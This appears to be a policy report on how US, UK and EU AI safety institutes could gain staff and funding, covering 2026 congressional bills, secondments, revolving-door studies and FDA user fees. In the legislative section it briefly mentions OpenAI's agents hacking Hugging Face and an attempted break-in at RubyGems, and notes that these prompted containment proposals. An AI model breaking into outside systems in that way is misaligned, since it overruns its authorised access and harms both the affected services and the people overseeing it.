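Two proposals from 2026 would give it one. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363) is the House Science Committee's bill. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* is a much broader draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who also sponsored the Science Committee's bill, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

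| | House Science bill | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Money authorised | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027-2032 | $100 million a year, fiscal 2027-2029, plus fees |
| Experts hired outside normal civil service rules | At most 15 | No limit |
| Powers over companies | None; companies volunteer for testing | Licenses auditors, receives incident reports and refers breaches to the Attorney General |
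| Publication | The director may publish evaluations | The director publishes summaries of audit findings, with redactions |
| Expiry | After five years | After three years |
| Stage | Passed by the committee in June 2026 | Discussion draft, followed by the FRONTIER Act in July |

At AISI's cost per technical employee, $20 million would support about 24 people and $100 million about 120. The larger sum is within the $67-155 million a year that the Federation of American Scientists memo proposed for its expanded centre.

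The cap on experts could matter as much as the money. Both texts would let the Commerce Secretary pay scientists and engineers up to the Vice President's official salary, a little under $300,000. Fifteen people at that rate would cost less than $4.5 million a year, so under the Science bill the centre would fill its highly paid posts long before it ran out of money. It could hire others only on ordinary government terms. The Great American AI Act draft would also remove a similar limit of 15 that already applies to NIST.

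Obernolte himself thinks $20 million is too little. At the committee's meeting he proposed raising it to $100 million and removing the hiring cap, then withdrew both amendments, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. He admitted that nobody yet knew exactly how much the centre needed. The chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but did not want to delay the bill over it, and the committee passed the bill unanimously. By mid-September, none of the AI bills that House committees had approved had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

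The Great American AI Act draft would make the centre less dependent on appropriations by letting it charge fees to large developers and the auditors it licenses. It could spend the money without further approval from Congress, so appropriators who preferred a $10 million budget could no longer keep the centre at that size. The fees could not exceed the centre's costs, and many would come from the companies it is meant to oversee.

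The draft would also give the centre better information than the EU gets. A developer would have to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, and the definition includes losing control of a model even if nobody is harmed. The attempted break-in at RubyGems, which OpenAI did not formally report to the AI Office, would be much more likely to qualify under the draft than under the EU's rules.

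When the centre receives information from a company under its testing duties, both texts would bar federal, state and local governments from using it to regulate the company's related activities. This should make companies more candid. But if a test showed that a model's safeguards were inadequate, a regulator might have to find the same fault independently before it could act.

The broader draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state AI laws.

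### Three bills for a federal regulator

Obernolte and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, with Trahan among the original cosponsors. Its requirements depend on a developer's size and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. He also pressed for a committee vote in September, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026), which reports both efforts.

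The July text did not mention CAISI. It gave the main responsibilities to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint without a Senate vote. The department's other under secretaries need Senate confirmation, as the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out. The post attributes this difference to the drafters simply giving the old job of CAISI director a grander title. If so, a drafting accident would have left one of the most important AI regulators in the world with less scrutiny than officials in charge of much smaller matters.

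By 4 December Trahan had produced a revised FRONTIER Act, and two stronger proposals had joined it. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues describe these differences:

- The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
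- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, is a licensing system. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act is the least advanced of the three. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and then a discussion draft. Most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Its evaluators would probably be the hardest staff to recruit, because they would need the skill to follow a developer's internal research and the independence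 to report on it.

None of the three has become law. If one did, Congress would still have to appropriate any money it authorised, and the new regulator would at first compete with CAISI for the same experts.

### The case against a stronger regulator

Some opponents would accept a federal law if it replaced state rules. Londono (2026) discusses a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He argues that a national framework could benefit consumers and industry, but only as a single law that overrides state rules, and he calls a patchwork of rules "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". The three December proposals would not override state rules, so a developer could satisfy a federal evaluator and still face stricter rules in several states.

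Requiring approval could also give the government more work than it can do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says of one proposal for mandatory testing that the requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". Suppose five developers each release four models a year, and each review takes six people four weeks. The reviews would take 480 person-weeks, enough to occupy nearly 11 people who each work 45 weeks a year. If the centre has 12 technical staff, it would have almost nobody left to build new tests, and would have to delay models or approve them after a superficial check. With 120 staff, the same reviews would take less than a tenth of its time.

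Congress could solve this problem by funding the regulator before its approval requirement begins. The institute also suggests that government-run assessments might be faster and more independent than assessments by a new private industry, since there are only about five frontier developers.

A more serious objection is that a government with the power to block dangerous models could misuse it to block the models of a company it dislikes. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon makes this easy to imagine, particularly because the NSA was reportedly using the company's Mythos model at the time. Under the MONITOR Act, a president in a similar dispute might slow the approval of a company's next model and give a technical reason that could be hard for outsiders to disprove.

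The president already has informal influence over releases, as the September request to OpenAI and Anthropic showed. A licensing law could give companies more protection than they have now if it required written reasons, set a deadline for each decision and let companies appeal to a court. Without those safeguards, it would give the government another way to pressure them.

### Would a founding statute have prevented the events of 2026?

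The House Science bill would have done very little to prevent the changes of director. Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary appoints the director, and the substitute text prepared for the committee vote keeps that provision (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill sets no fixed term and does not limit the reasons for dismissal, so the department could still have replaced Burns with Fall, and no statute could have kept Fall from resigning.

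The bill would have made it slightly harder to halt publication, because it leaves the choice to the director, who "may" publish an evaluation. A determined director could have cited this provision and refused Cairncross's instruction. But the Secretary can dismiss the director, so refusing would have been a considerable risk, particularly in the months after Burns lost the job.

The bill might have helped most with the move to the White House. It keeps the centre in NIST but gives its director a seat in any White House process on AI policy and allows the director to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The centre would then have had some of the influence that supporters of the move wanted, while its staff still worked for NIST. But the bill would not stop a White House official from calling staff and telling them what to do.

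A statute would mainly protect the centre from closure. A Commerce Secretary can currently rename, shrink or close it, but closing a body that Congress created would normally require another law. This protection would be useful, but it would last only five years under the Science bill and three under the Great American AI Act draft.

Protecting the centre's independence would take different provisions. Congress could require Senate confirmation and a fixed term for the director. It could also forbid dismissal without good cause, but the courts might not accept this, because in 2020 the Supreme Court struck down that protection for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. A duty to publish would be simpler and probably safer in court. The law could give the director 60 days to publish a summary of each evaluation, with redactions for security, and require a written explanation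 to Congress for anything withheld. In June 2026 this duty would have improved public oversight more than another $10 million. Officials could still classify too much, but they would have to justify it to people like Budd.

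## Secondments and university partnerships

CAISSI can't afford a large permanent team, and the EU AI Office takes months to hire anyone. Both could instead borrow experts through secondments from universities, public bodies or companies. They could also form partnerships in which academics stay at their universities and do research for an institute or advise it.

### How governments borrow people

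The main American scheme dates from the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. It lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, state and local governments, federally funded research centres and some non-profit organisations. Agencies can do this without the traditional federal hiring process, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Hiring and Placement*.

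The agency and the lending organization sign a written agreement that covers the person's duties, pay, supervision and right to return to their old job or a comparable one. An assignment can be full-time or part-time, and it can last up to two years and be extended by up to two more. The agency may pay all, some or none of the cost. According to *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, the guide to the scheme from the federal personnel office (OPM), the side that benefits more should normally pay more.

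Secondees to the agency can lead a project and assign work but can't rate or discipline federal staff. Federal criminal law forbids secondees to disclose confidential information or to take part in any matter in which their home organisation has a financial interest.

AI companies can't lend staff under this scheme, but non-profits can if an agency certifies them first. The regulation, published in the eCFR, covers organisations that mainly provide research, advice or similar services to governments, or to universities "concerned with public management". An independent evaluator such as SecureBio might qualify. The scheme also excludes students who work as research or teaching assistants, which is a loss in AI because doctoral students do much of the hands-on work in university groups.

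A company engineer would need a different route. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flexible Hiring Options for Federal Managers* (2023) describes Schedule A(r), which allows appointments of one to four years, including for exchange programmes with industry. These appointments are closer to the "tours of duty" that Michael Kratsios wanted for people who can test AI models.

The EU uses seconded national experts. In December 2025 the European Commission advertised a 24-month post for one in the AI Office, to start in the second quarter of 2026. The expert's employer continues to pay the salary and social security, and the Commission may add allowances, according to the Commission's *Vacancy Notice for a Post of Seconded National Expert* (2025). Candidates apply through their government's mission to the EU and must follow the Commission's rules on confidentiality, loyalty and conflicts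 of interest.

A seconded expert's employer must be a public administration or an intergovernmental organisation, though the Commission may make a special exception for someone from a university, an independent research institute or another public body. The Commission can get an expert this way at very little cost, but mostly from employers with few people experienced in frontier models. The December post was also in the unit that promotes AI innovation, so filling it would not have added anyone to the two units that supervise model developers.

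Britain is more open to staff from companies. Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap* describes the civil service's formal schemes for bringing in private-sector staff, including finance professionals from banks and similar firms. But AISI's best-known recruits from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had left those companies, so they were not secondees. The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* reports that AISI's predecessor recruited two university researchers, Yarin Gal and David Krueger, as research leads within its first 81 days.

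The number of secondees at the AI bodies is hard to establish. Von Knebel reports that Canada aims to bring in 50 outside leaders through its exchange programme, but they would work across the public service and come from finance and science as well as technology.

### The Senate's rules for temporary fellows

A Senate bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, would make agencies disclose these numbers. Each agency's inspector general would have to audit its use of "temporary fellows" every year, recording how many there are, who pays them, what they do and under which authority the agency took them on. Four senators introduced the bill in February 2026, according to the U.S. Senate record. Modern Action, a website that tracks legislation, lists it as still in committee. The House discussion draft, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), has a section with the same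 title.

Under the Senate bill, a fellow and the head of the agency would both have to certify, before any AI work began, that the fellow would not perform "inherently governmental functions". A 1998 law defines these, broadly, as work so closely tied to the public interest that only government employees should do it. The definition normally excludes gathering information and giving advice. A fellow could therefore test a model and recommend a response, but a federal employee would have to decide on the response.

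However, the bill has a gap because it defines a temporary fellow as someone who works for an agency without being a federal employee. Under the 1970 Act, an agency can borrow a professor through a temporary appointment, which makes the professor a federal employee for the duration, or through a detail, which leaves the university as the only employer. The new rules would seem to apply to the detail but not to the appointment, even if the work and the conflict of interest were identical.

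The same bill would let NIST hire 30 specially paid technical experts, up from 15. For testing unreleased models, the 15 extra posts could be more useful than a larger number of fellows, because the experts would be federal employees and could make the decisions as well as run the tests.

### Evidence on conflicts of interest

A secondee from an AI company has a reason to be lenient, because the company decides their next salary and promotion. Staff who hope to join a company later have a similar reason. But ambition can also make people stricter. If companies hire regulators for their skill, ambitious regulators will want to show it, for example by winning difficult cases.

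deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, tested both possibilities at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator. They traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 196 of the lawyers still worked at the SEC and 37 had left for employers other than law firms. The other 103, about 31%, had joined private law firms, which may defend companies against the SEC.

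The study measured how tough enforcement was by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings ran alongside the civil case, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally. It did not count wins, because 93% of the cases ended in a settlement, which can be strict or soft.

The lawyers who later joined law firms won higher damages in cases that included damages, but did not differ from their colleagues on the other two measures. Compared with lawyers who joined a typical firm, those who joined a firm at the 75th percentile of specialisation in defending SEC cases had won 28% higher damages. Their cases were also 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to include a charge against the chief executive. The specialised firms seem to have hired lawyers who had been tough opponents rather than friendly ones.

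However, some outcomes were weaker when lawyers who left for specialist firms had been based in Washington, near the SEC's senior officials, or joined firms with many former SEC staff. Contacts may be worth more than toughness in those cases.

The study could not observe the most tempting favour, bringing no case at all, because the SEC does not release data on people it investigated but did not charge. An AI institute has the same problem, because an evaluator who chose not to run an awkward test would leave no bad result to find. Hayes (2015), in *Discussion of “The revolving door and the SEC’s enforcement outcomes”*, focuses on how the study measured the lawyers' incentives and the quality of oversight, the two hardest things to measure.

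The evidence from patents points the other way. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, examined about 1.02 million applications to the US patent office. An examiner decides whether each applicant gets a patent, and many examiners leave for law firms that file applications on behalf of inventors. The data covered more than 10,000 examiners, according to Chicago Booth's *Should We Stop the Revolving Door?*

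Patent examiners who later joined a law firm granted 12.6-17.6% more patents to that firm than to other firms, a difference of 8.5-11.9 percentage points. The lower figures come from the strictest comparison, which accounts for some examiners being generally more generous and some firms generally filing better applications. The patent office assigns applications almost at random within each specialist group, so examiners could not have produced this result by picking the firm's easy cases.

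A friendly examiner might simply have liked that firm's work. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore ran several more tests:

- Examiners were also lenient towards firms that had not hired them but were in the same postcode as the one that did. In the strictest comparison, the difference was 5 percentage points.
- The effect was larger in years when firms were hiring many examiners. Firms hired about three times as many in a good year such as 2005 as in 2009, during the recession.
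- Examiners who later left were more generous to firms near the place where they had studied, which also predicted where they would find work. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such pattern.

The extra patents were also worse. Later patents cited them 21-27% less often, which suggests that some should not have existed.

Both results can be right because they describe different jobs. An SEC lawyer opposes a company in public, and a law firm looking for a good litigator can see the result. A patent examiner can do small favours many times a year for a firm that also hires examiners, and supervisors mostly approve junior examiners' decisions with little checking.

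Hoping for a job at an AI company should make an evaluator tougher when testing its safeguards, because finding a way round them demonstrates a skill the company would pay for. But somebody also has to decide when to stop looking, how to word the conclusion and whether a fault is serious enough to take to ministers. Like granting a patent, these decisions depend on judgement and outsiders rarely see them, so the same evaluator could be lenient when making them.

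Neither study covers secondments. The closest evidence is a smaller test by deHaan and colleagues of lawyers who had joined the SEC from private law firms. They found no systematic difference in enforcement across 195 combinations of lawyer and case. That is mildly reassuring about people who have left industry for government, but secondees are still tied to their original employer. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, call the research on SEC staff inconclusive. Von Knebel cites evidence that commissioners who later join industry become more supportive of it in their last year in office. It would be a mistake to apply either the 28% or the 12.6% to an AI institute.

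### Safeguards, and what they cost

The usual safeguard is recusal, where people stay out of decisions about their own employer. This works well in a regulator that oversees thousands of companies, but there are only about five frontier AI developers. A secondee from one of them who avoided that company's models would be left with the models of its direct rivals. No developer would be happy to give a rival's engineer access to its next model before release, and one that objected could decline to send AISI the model.

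Company secondees are therefore best suited to work that doesn't involve a specific unreleased model, such as writing test software, designing cyber ranges or teaching permanent staff how companies train their systems. This work is still valuable, and an outside firm has already done some of it for AISI's Zero Energy range.

Cooling-off periods restrict what people can do after leaving government. Senior SEC officials may not appear before the SEC on behalf of a new employer's clients for one year. But they can still advise colleagues behind the scenes, as POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* notes about a former head of enforcement. Tabakovic and Wollmann do not think their results alone justify a ban. They say restrictions could discourage talented people from joining the patent office, and that the hope of a better job may make examiners work harder. Both concerns apply to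 AISI, which already pays much less than the companies do.

Secondees by definition return to their company, so it makes sense to restrict their duties on return rather than ban them from working there. For example, a returning engineer could spend a year off the team that negotiates with the institute and off any product that competes with a model they had tested. The institute would have to trust the company to enforce this, and breaches would be hard to detect.

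Limits on access are easier to enforce because the institute controls its own computers. It can keep a secondee out of the files on any company's unreleased models and record every attempt to open them. But a secondee who is kept out of those files can't help with the most urgent work.

The patent study also suggests a cheaper measure. Patent supervisors must review every decision by a junior examiner, but they are busy and have targets to meet, so the review achieves little. An AI institute makes far fewer decisions, so it could have a second person with no ties to the company check the raw results and sign the report. This would also catch honest mistakes.

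### AISI's research grants

AISI pays outside researchers through several grant programmes. The Systemic AI Safety Grants gave up to £200,000 each to 20 projects on protecting infrastructure and public systems from AI-related risks, according to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*. The grants therefore total at most £4 million.

The much larger Alignment Project funds research on making AI systems act as people intend. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, with up to £1 million for each. That averages about £450,000 per project. The researchers come from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Computer Weekly reports in *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* that they also get access to computing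 and mentoring from AISI's scientists.

The grants let AISI support researchers it could not have hired. A professor in Canada can work on an AISI problem without moving to London or giving up a permanent job. The projects also attract funding from others, including governments, charities and companies.

OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. It said its contribution would not influence which projects were chosen, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*, and AISI oversees the selection. This addresses the most direct form of influence, but AISI also tests OpenAI's models, and the programme could lose a fifth of its money if relations with the company went badly. AISI could reduce this risk by asking companies to commit their money several years in advance, so that none could withdraw it after an unwelcome report.

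AISI announced the first Alignment Project awards in February 2026, too recently to judge the research fairly. A useful result would be a method that AISI or a developer used, so AISI could ask each grant holder after two years who had adopted the work. A paper that nobody used might still be good science, but it would add little to regulatory capacity.

### Institutes at or near universities

Singapore chose the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute. The centre opened in 2022 with a grant of S$50 million (about US$37 million). By 2024 it had tested a frontier model by attacking it, according to the Centre for Future Generations. A university can evidently do practical testing, at least on models that a company has released or is willing to share.

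Singapore moved this quickly partly because it used an existing centre, so it already had researchers, offices and a contract system when it needed an AI safety institute. But the centre also does other work, including research on how to label AI-generated content, so the S$50 million doesn't measure what Singapore spends on frontier AI.

Canada's AI safety institute is part of the government, but outside researchers do much of its research. The 2024 budget gave it C$50 million over five years. CIFAR, a research organisation that supports academics across Canada, runs a programme for projects that researchers propose, while the National Research Council handles government-directed projects. This arrangement suits Canada, which has strong university groups in Montreal, Toronto and Edmonton but no leading frontier AI developer.

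Before Canada's AI safety institute opened, the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute argued in *What might the Canadian AI Safety Institute look like?* that the new body would need large companies to share their models. It suggested offering incentives or giving the new body powers to compel access and approve models before release. CIFAR's researchers and universities cannot supply those powers.

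### The EU's Scientific Panel

The EU's AI Act gives outside experts a formal role in enforcement through a 60-member Scientific Panel, which advises the AI Office on general-purpose models. Members must be independent of any AI developer, so the panel avoids the problem of company secondees.

The EU's earlier High-Level Expert Group on AI, which wrote ethical guidelines, shows why this matters. Only four of its 52 members were ethicists. According to von Knebel, one participant complained of the group's "extreme industrial weight", and the group removed proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens. Independence from employers doesn't fully protect against industry influence, though, because academics may also depend on companies for research funding.

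The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert" under Article 90 of the AI Act. The panel can send one to the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that a model meets the conditions for "systemic risk" and should be subject to the heavier duties. The alert must give reasons. The Commission may then use its powers over the developer, including by evaluating the model, but it doesn't have to.

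An alert lets the Commission evaluate a model without first requesting information. It also brings in people who can judge the model's abilities directly. The AI Office's staff can't follow every new model and paper, but 60 specialists in different fields might notice a problem sooner.

However, panel members have other jobs. If each gave the panel two days a month, the total would be 120 days a month, equivalent to about six full-time staff. Members also lack routine access to developers' unreleased models and internal documents. The panel can ask the Commission to request information from a company on its behalf, but it first needs a reason to ask. Alerts are therefore most likely for risks that outsiders can see, such as a dangerous ability in a model already on sale. The panel would probably learn of an accident inside a laboratory only after the company or a victim had disclosed it.

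The Commission can also appoint panel members to carry out an evaluation. They would then need access to confidential information and would do much the same job as a secondee or contractor.

### Work that outsiders can and cannot do

Academics need publications to advance their careers, but companies share unreleased models on condition that testers keep the details secret. A researcher could spend six months on a confidential evaluation and have no publication to show a hiring committee. This affects junior researchers most, because a gap in publications does less harm to a professor with a permanent post.

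Security rules also make secondments simpler than partnerships. A university team can download an open-weight model and study it on its own computers, but an institute that holds a leading model's weights can't send copies to a campus. Researchers have to pass security checks, work in the institute's secure building and leave their results there. The Senate bill would allow only the company and the testing centre to see the company's confidential material, and would let the centre's parent agency share only combined information that doesn't identify anyone. A fellow working inside the centre could presumably read the material, but colleagues at the university could not.

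| Task | University team | Secondee from a university or public body | Secondee from an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop test methods on open-weight models | Yes, and publish them | Yes | Yes |
| Build test software and environments | Yes, if secrecy isn't essential | Yes | Yes |
| Test an unreleased model | Rarely | Yes, with clearance and the developer's consent | Usually not |
| Advise on what a result means | Yes, from public information | Yes | Only where there is no conflict |
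| Order a company to act or impose a fine | No | No | No |

Universities and institutes can split some tasks. A university could develop a way of measuring whether a model helps with biological attacks, publish the method and test it on older models. The institute could then write new questions and use them on an unreleased model. It would keep the questions private, because a developer's next model might otherwise learn the answers from the published paper.

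Institutes could also reduce the publication problem by agreeing in advance that a researcher may publish a delayed account, with dangerous details removed, once the model is on sale. AISI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra came out two weeks after the launch, so the delay need not be long. CAISSI would have found it harder to make such a promise in June 2026, when officials told it to stop publishing.

### Cost and speed compared with hiring

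| Route | Who pays | Length | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US assignment under the 1970 Act | Agency, lender or both | Up to 2 years, plus 2 | Skips the traditional hiring process |
| EU seconded national expert | Home employer, with possible EU allowances | 2 years at first | Planned start 1-4 months after the deadline |
| EU contract staff | Commission | 1 year at first, up to 6 | Planned start 4-16 months after the deadline |
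| AISI Alignment Project grant | AISI and other funders | Varies by project | Awards about 5 months after the deadline |

A secondment is usually faster than hiring, though it isn't immediate. The advertisement for the EU expert appeared in December 2025, more than three months before the earliest planned start. Grants can take longer. The Alignment Project opened on 30 July 2025 and closed to applicants on 10 September, according to the AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, and the first awards came on 20 February 2026. Nearly seven months passed between launch and award, before any research had started, and a good recruiter could hire an engineer in that time.

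An EU national expert costs the Commission very little because another public body pays the salary. European taxpayers still fund it, and the lending government loses an expert it may also need. Seconding a company engineer to AISI is harder. Anthropic advertised salaries of about £250,000 in London in 2025. If AISI reimbursed the company at that rate, it would be paying the secondee far more than its own staff, which would annoy them. If the company kept paying, AISI would be accepting a gift worth about £250,000 a year from a business it tests, which would worry people outside the institute.

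Grants are cheaper per project than AISI's own researchers. AISI spends up to £660,000 a year on each technical employee, including computing and support. At that rate, an average grant costs about as much as employing one for eight months. But this comparison makes grants look better than they are because it leaves out flexibility. AISI can move an employee to an urgent test the next morning, while a grant holder continues with the project AISI agreed to fund.

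The short stay also reduces what a secondee contributes. If a newcomer takes six months to become fully productive, a six-month posting includes no fully productive time. Someone who has already run similar tests elsewhere might need only a few weeks, so it makes sense to borrow experienced people for specific tasks and hire less experienced ones for longer. The Longterm Wiki lists bonuses of 20% for secondments and 15% for partnerships without citing a source, and none of these figures supports them.

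Borrowed staff also need permanent colleagues who can learn from them. Von Knebel warns that temporary experts can make a regulator more dependent on outsiders if it doesn't build expertise of its own. If CAISSI borrowed three people for two years each, at staggered dates, one would leave every eight months, taking whatever they had not written down or taught to someone else. OPM requires the agreement for an American assignment to state how the person will use their new skills afterwards, which mainly benefits the lender. An AI institute could add a condition for its own benefit, such as a final month in which a permanent employee runs the secondee's tests without help.

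## Drug regulation: fees that paid for more reviewers

Secondments and grants bring in experts temporarily, but a permanent team needs lasting income. In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines, began charging those companies to review their applications. It spent the fees on more reviewers, and researchers have estimated how much the extra staff sped up its decisions.

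### The bargain of 1992

Drug companies were willing to pay because they could not sell a new drug without the FDA's permission. Congress created that requirement in 1938, after a liquid medicine containing an antifreeze ingredient killed more than 100 people. The FDA had only 60 days to reject a drug. A second law, in 1962, gave it 180 days and introduced trials to test whether drugs worked, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes an official approval system for frontier AI.

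In practice, reviews took far longer than 180 days. The average in 1991 was 33 months, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Each month of waiting used up part of a company's patent term and kept patients from a treatment that might help them.

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, companies would pay fees, and in return the FDA would hire more reviewers to clear its backlog of overdue applications and meet specific performance goals, according to the FDA's *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act*. The main goal was to decide 90% of applications on time. The limit became six months for "priority" drugs and 12 months for others, reduced to 10 months from 1997. Priority drugs are those that promise a significant improvement on existing treatments. A refusal counts as a decision, so the FDA can meet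 its deadline without approving the drug.

The application fee more than doubled in three years, from $100,000 in 1993 to $233,000 in 1996, according to Olson's *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA*. HealthDay's *FDA Approving, Recalling Drugs at a Faster Pace* puts total fees at about $700 million over the five years of the Act's second version, and reports that the industry expected to pay $1.2 billion over the next five. For fiscal 2025, FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024) gives a base of $1.36 billion, nearly ten times the yearly average under the second version, without adjusting for inflation.

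The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 staff in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. The fees can't explain all of this growth, since the first 11 years came before the Act. But GAO, the federal auditor, concluded in *Food and Drug Administration* (2002) that the Act's fees had paid for more reviewers and that new drugs had reached Americans sooner as a result.

The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. Approval times had already been falling by about 1.7% a year before the Act. At that rate, the average would have reached about 28 months by 2001, so the earlier trend could account for around five of the 14 months saved. Review times continued to improve after 2001. Advisory Board (2020) reports a median of 10.1 months for standard applications in 2018, compared with 2.8 years for all applications between 1986 and 1992.

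### What another hundred staff achieved

The Act changed both the number of reviewers and the source of their pay. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) investigated which mattered more, using 843 applications that companies submitted between 1977 and 2000. Taxpayers alone paid for the reviewers for about the first 15 of those years, and companies paid part of the cost after that. The amount of funding seemed to matter much more than its source. Review times fell by 3.3 months for every 100 additional FDA staff.

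The study's figure links a number of staff to a measured result, which no published estimate for AI safety institutes does. It is less precise than a sample of 843 suggests. Staffing changes for the whole agency at once, so the study covers only 24 years of staffing levels. Other things also changed in those years, including the deadlines and the pressure from patient groups.

The rate of 3.3 months saved per 100 added staff also can't hold indefinitely. The drug centre added 1,354 people between 1981 and 2005, which at that rate would have cut review times by 45 months, more than the average review took in 1991.

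A proportional effect is more plausible. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) estimates that each additional employee of the drug centre raised a drug's chance of approval in any given month by about 0.1%. For 100 employees, this compounds to about 10%, though it could be anywhere from 5% to 16% because the published figure is rounded. If a drug's chance of approval were the same every month, a 10% increase would shorten the average review by about a tenth. That would save three months when reviews take 33 months, close to the earlier estimate, but only one month when they take ten.

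Hiring therefore helps most where there is a long queue. The EU AI Office may have one, since it was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic about fifteen weeks after its first requests. AISI, by contrast, had GPT-6.2 Astra for four days, so more engineers could have run more tests but could not have shortened the wait for a result much.

The FDA's 2025 staff cuts may eventually show whether losing staff lengthens review times. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2025) estimated that if reviews took nine months longer, only about three months' worth of approvals would still fall in the first year. That estimate assumes a delay and does not measure the effect of the cuts.

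The FDA would have to lose about 270 people to cause such a delay at the 2003 rate, or about 640 by the proportional estimate, starting from a ten-month review. Comparing the FDA's review divisions could give a better estimate, if some lost many more people than others.

### Benefits and harms of faster approval

Faster drug reviews are worthwhile only if the decisions remain good. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) put a value on both speed and the quality of decisions. Using American data on drug sales, review times and withdrawal times, they estimated that getting drugs to market sooner gained producers $7-11 billion and consumers $7-20 billion. They also estimated that earlier access saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life.

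They compared this with an "extreme upper bound" of about 56,000 years of life lost to drugs that companies submitted under the Act and later withdrew for safety reasons. For this figure, they deliberately made harsh assumptions, blaming the Act for every such withdrawal and supposing that the drugs had helped nobody.

The weak point is the count of people harmed, which came from reports that patients, doctors and companies chose to send to the FDA. Many never send one. For Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck introduced in 1999 and withdrew in 2004, the reports implied 1,349 deaths. Epidemiologists who used the records of a large Californian health plan instead estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks nationally, 44% of them fatal. At 16.2 years of life lost per death, the figure that Philipson and colleagues used, even the lower estimate implies:

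88,000 × 0.44 × 16.2 ≈ 627,000 years of life lost

One drug could therefore have taken twice as many years of life as the whole programme saved. An FDA official dismissed the epidemiologists' estimate of deaths as the product of a mathematical model and its assumptions. It is also unclear whether the FDA would have rejected Vioxx after a longer review. The case shows how much a single mistake can change the balance of benefit and harm, but it doesn't prove that the Act did more harm than good.

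An AI regulator would face a worse version of the same problem. Most models it cleared would probably cause little harm, so quick reviews would look successful for years until a cleared model caused serious harm. Average review time would therefore be a poor measure of the regulator's performance.

### Decisions just before the deadline

The deadlines changed the timing of the FDA's decisions. In their 2012 paper, Carpenter and colleagues followed 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. Before the Act, a priority drug still under review was less likely to be approved in the sixth month than in the fourth or the eighth. Once the six-month limit applied, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, and nearly twelve times as likely as in the eighth.

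For standard drugs, the peak came in the twelfth month while the limit was 12 months. When the limit was cut to 10 months, the peak moved to the tenth month, though it was less sharp. This shift is hard to explain except by the deadline.

Whether the rush made decisions worse is more controversial. In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter and his co-authors Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14% of drugs approved near a deadline were later withdrawn or given a "black box" warning, compared with 3% of other drugs. Black box warnings are the most prominent safety warnings on a drug's label.

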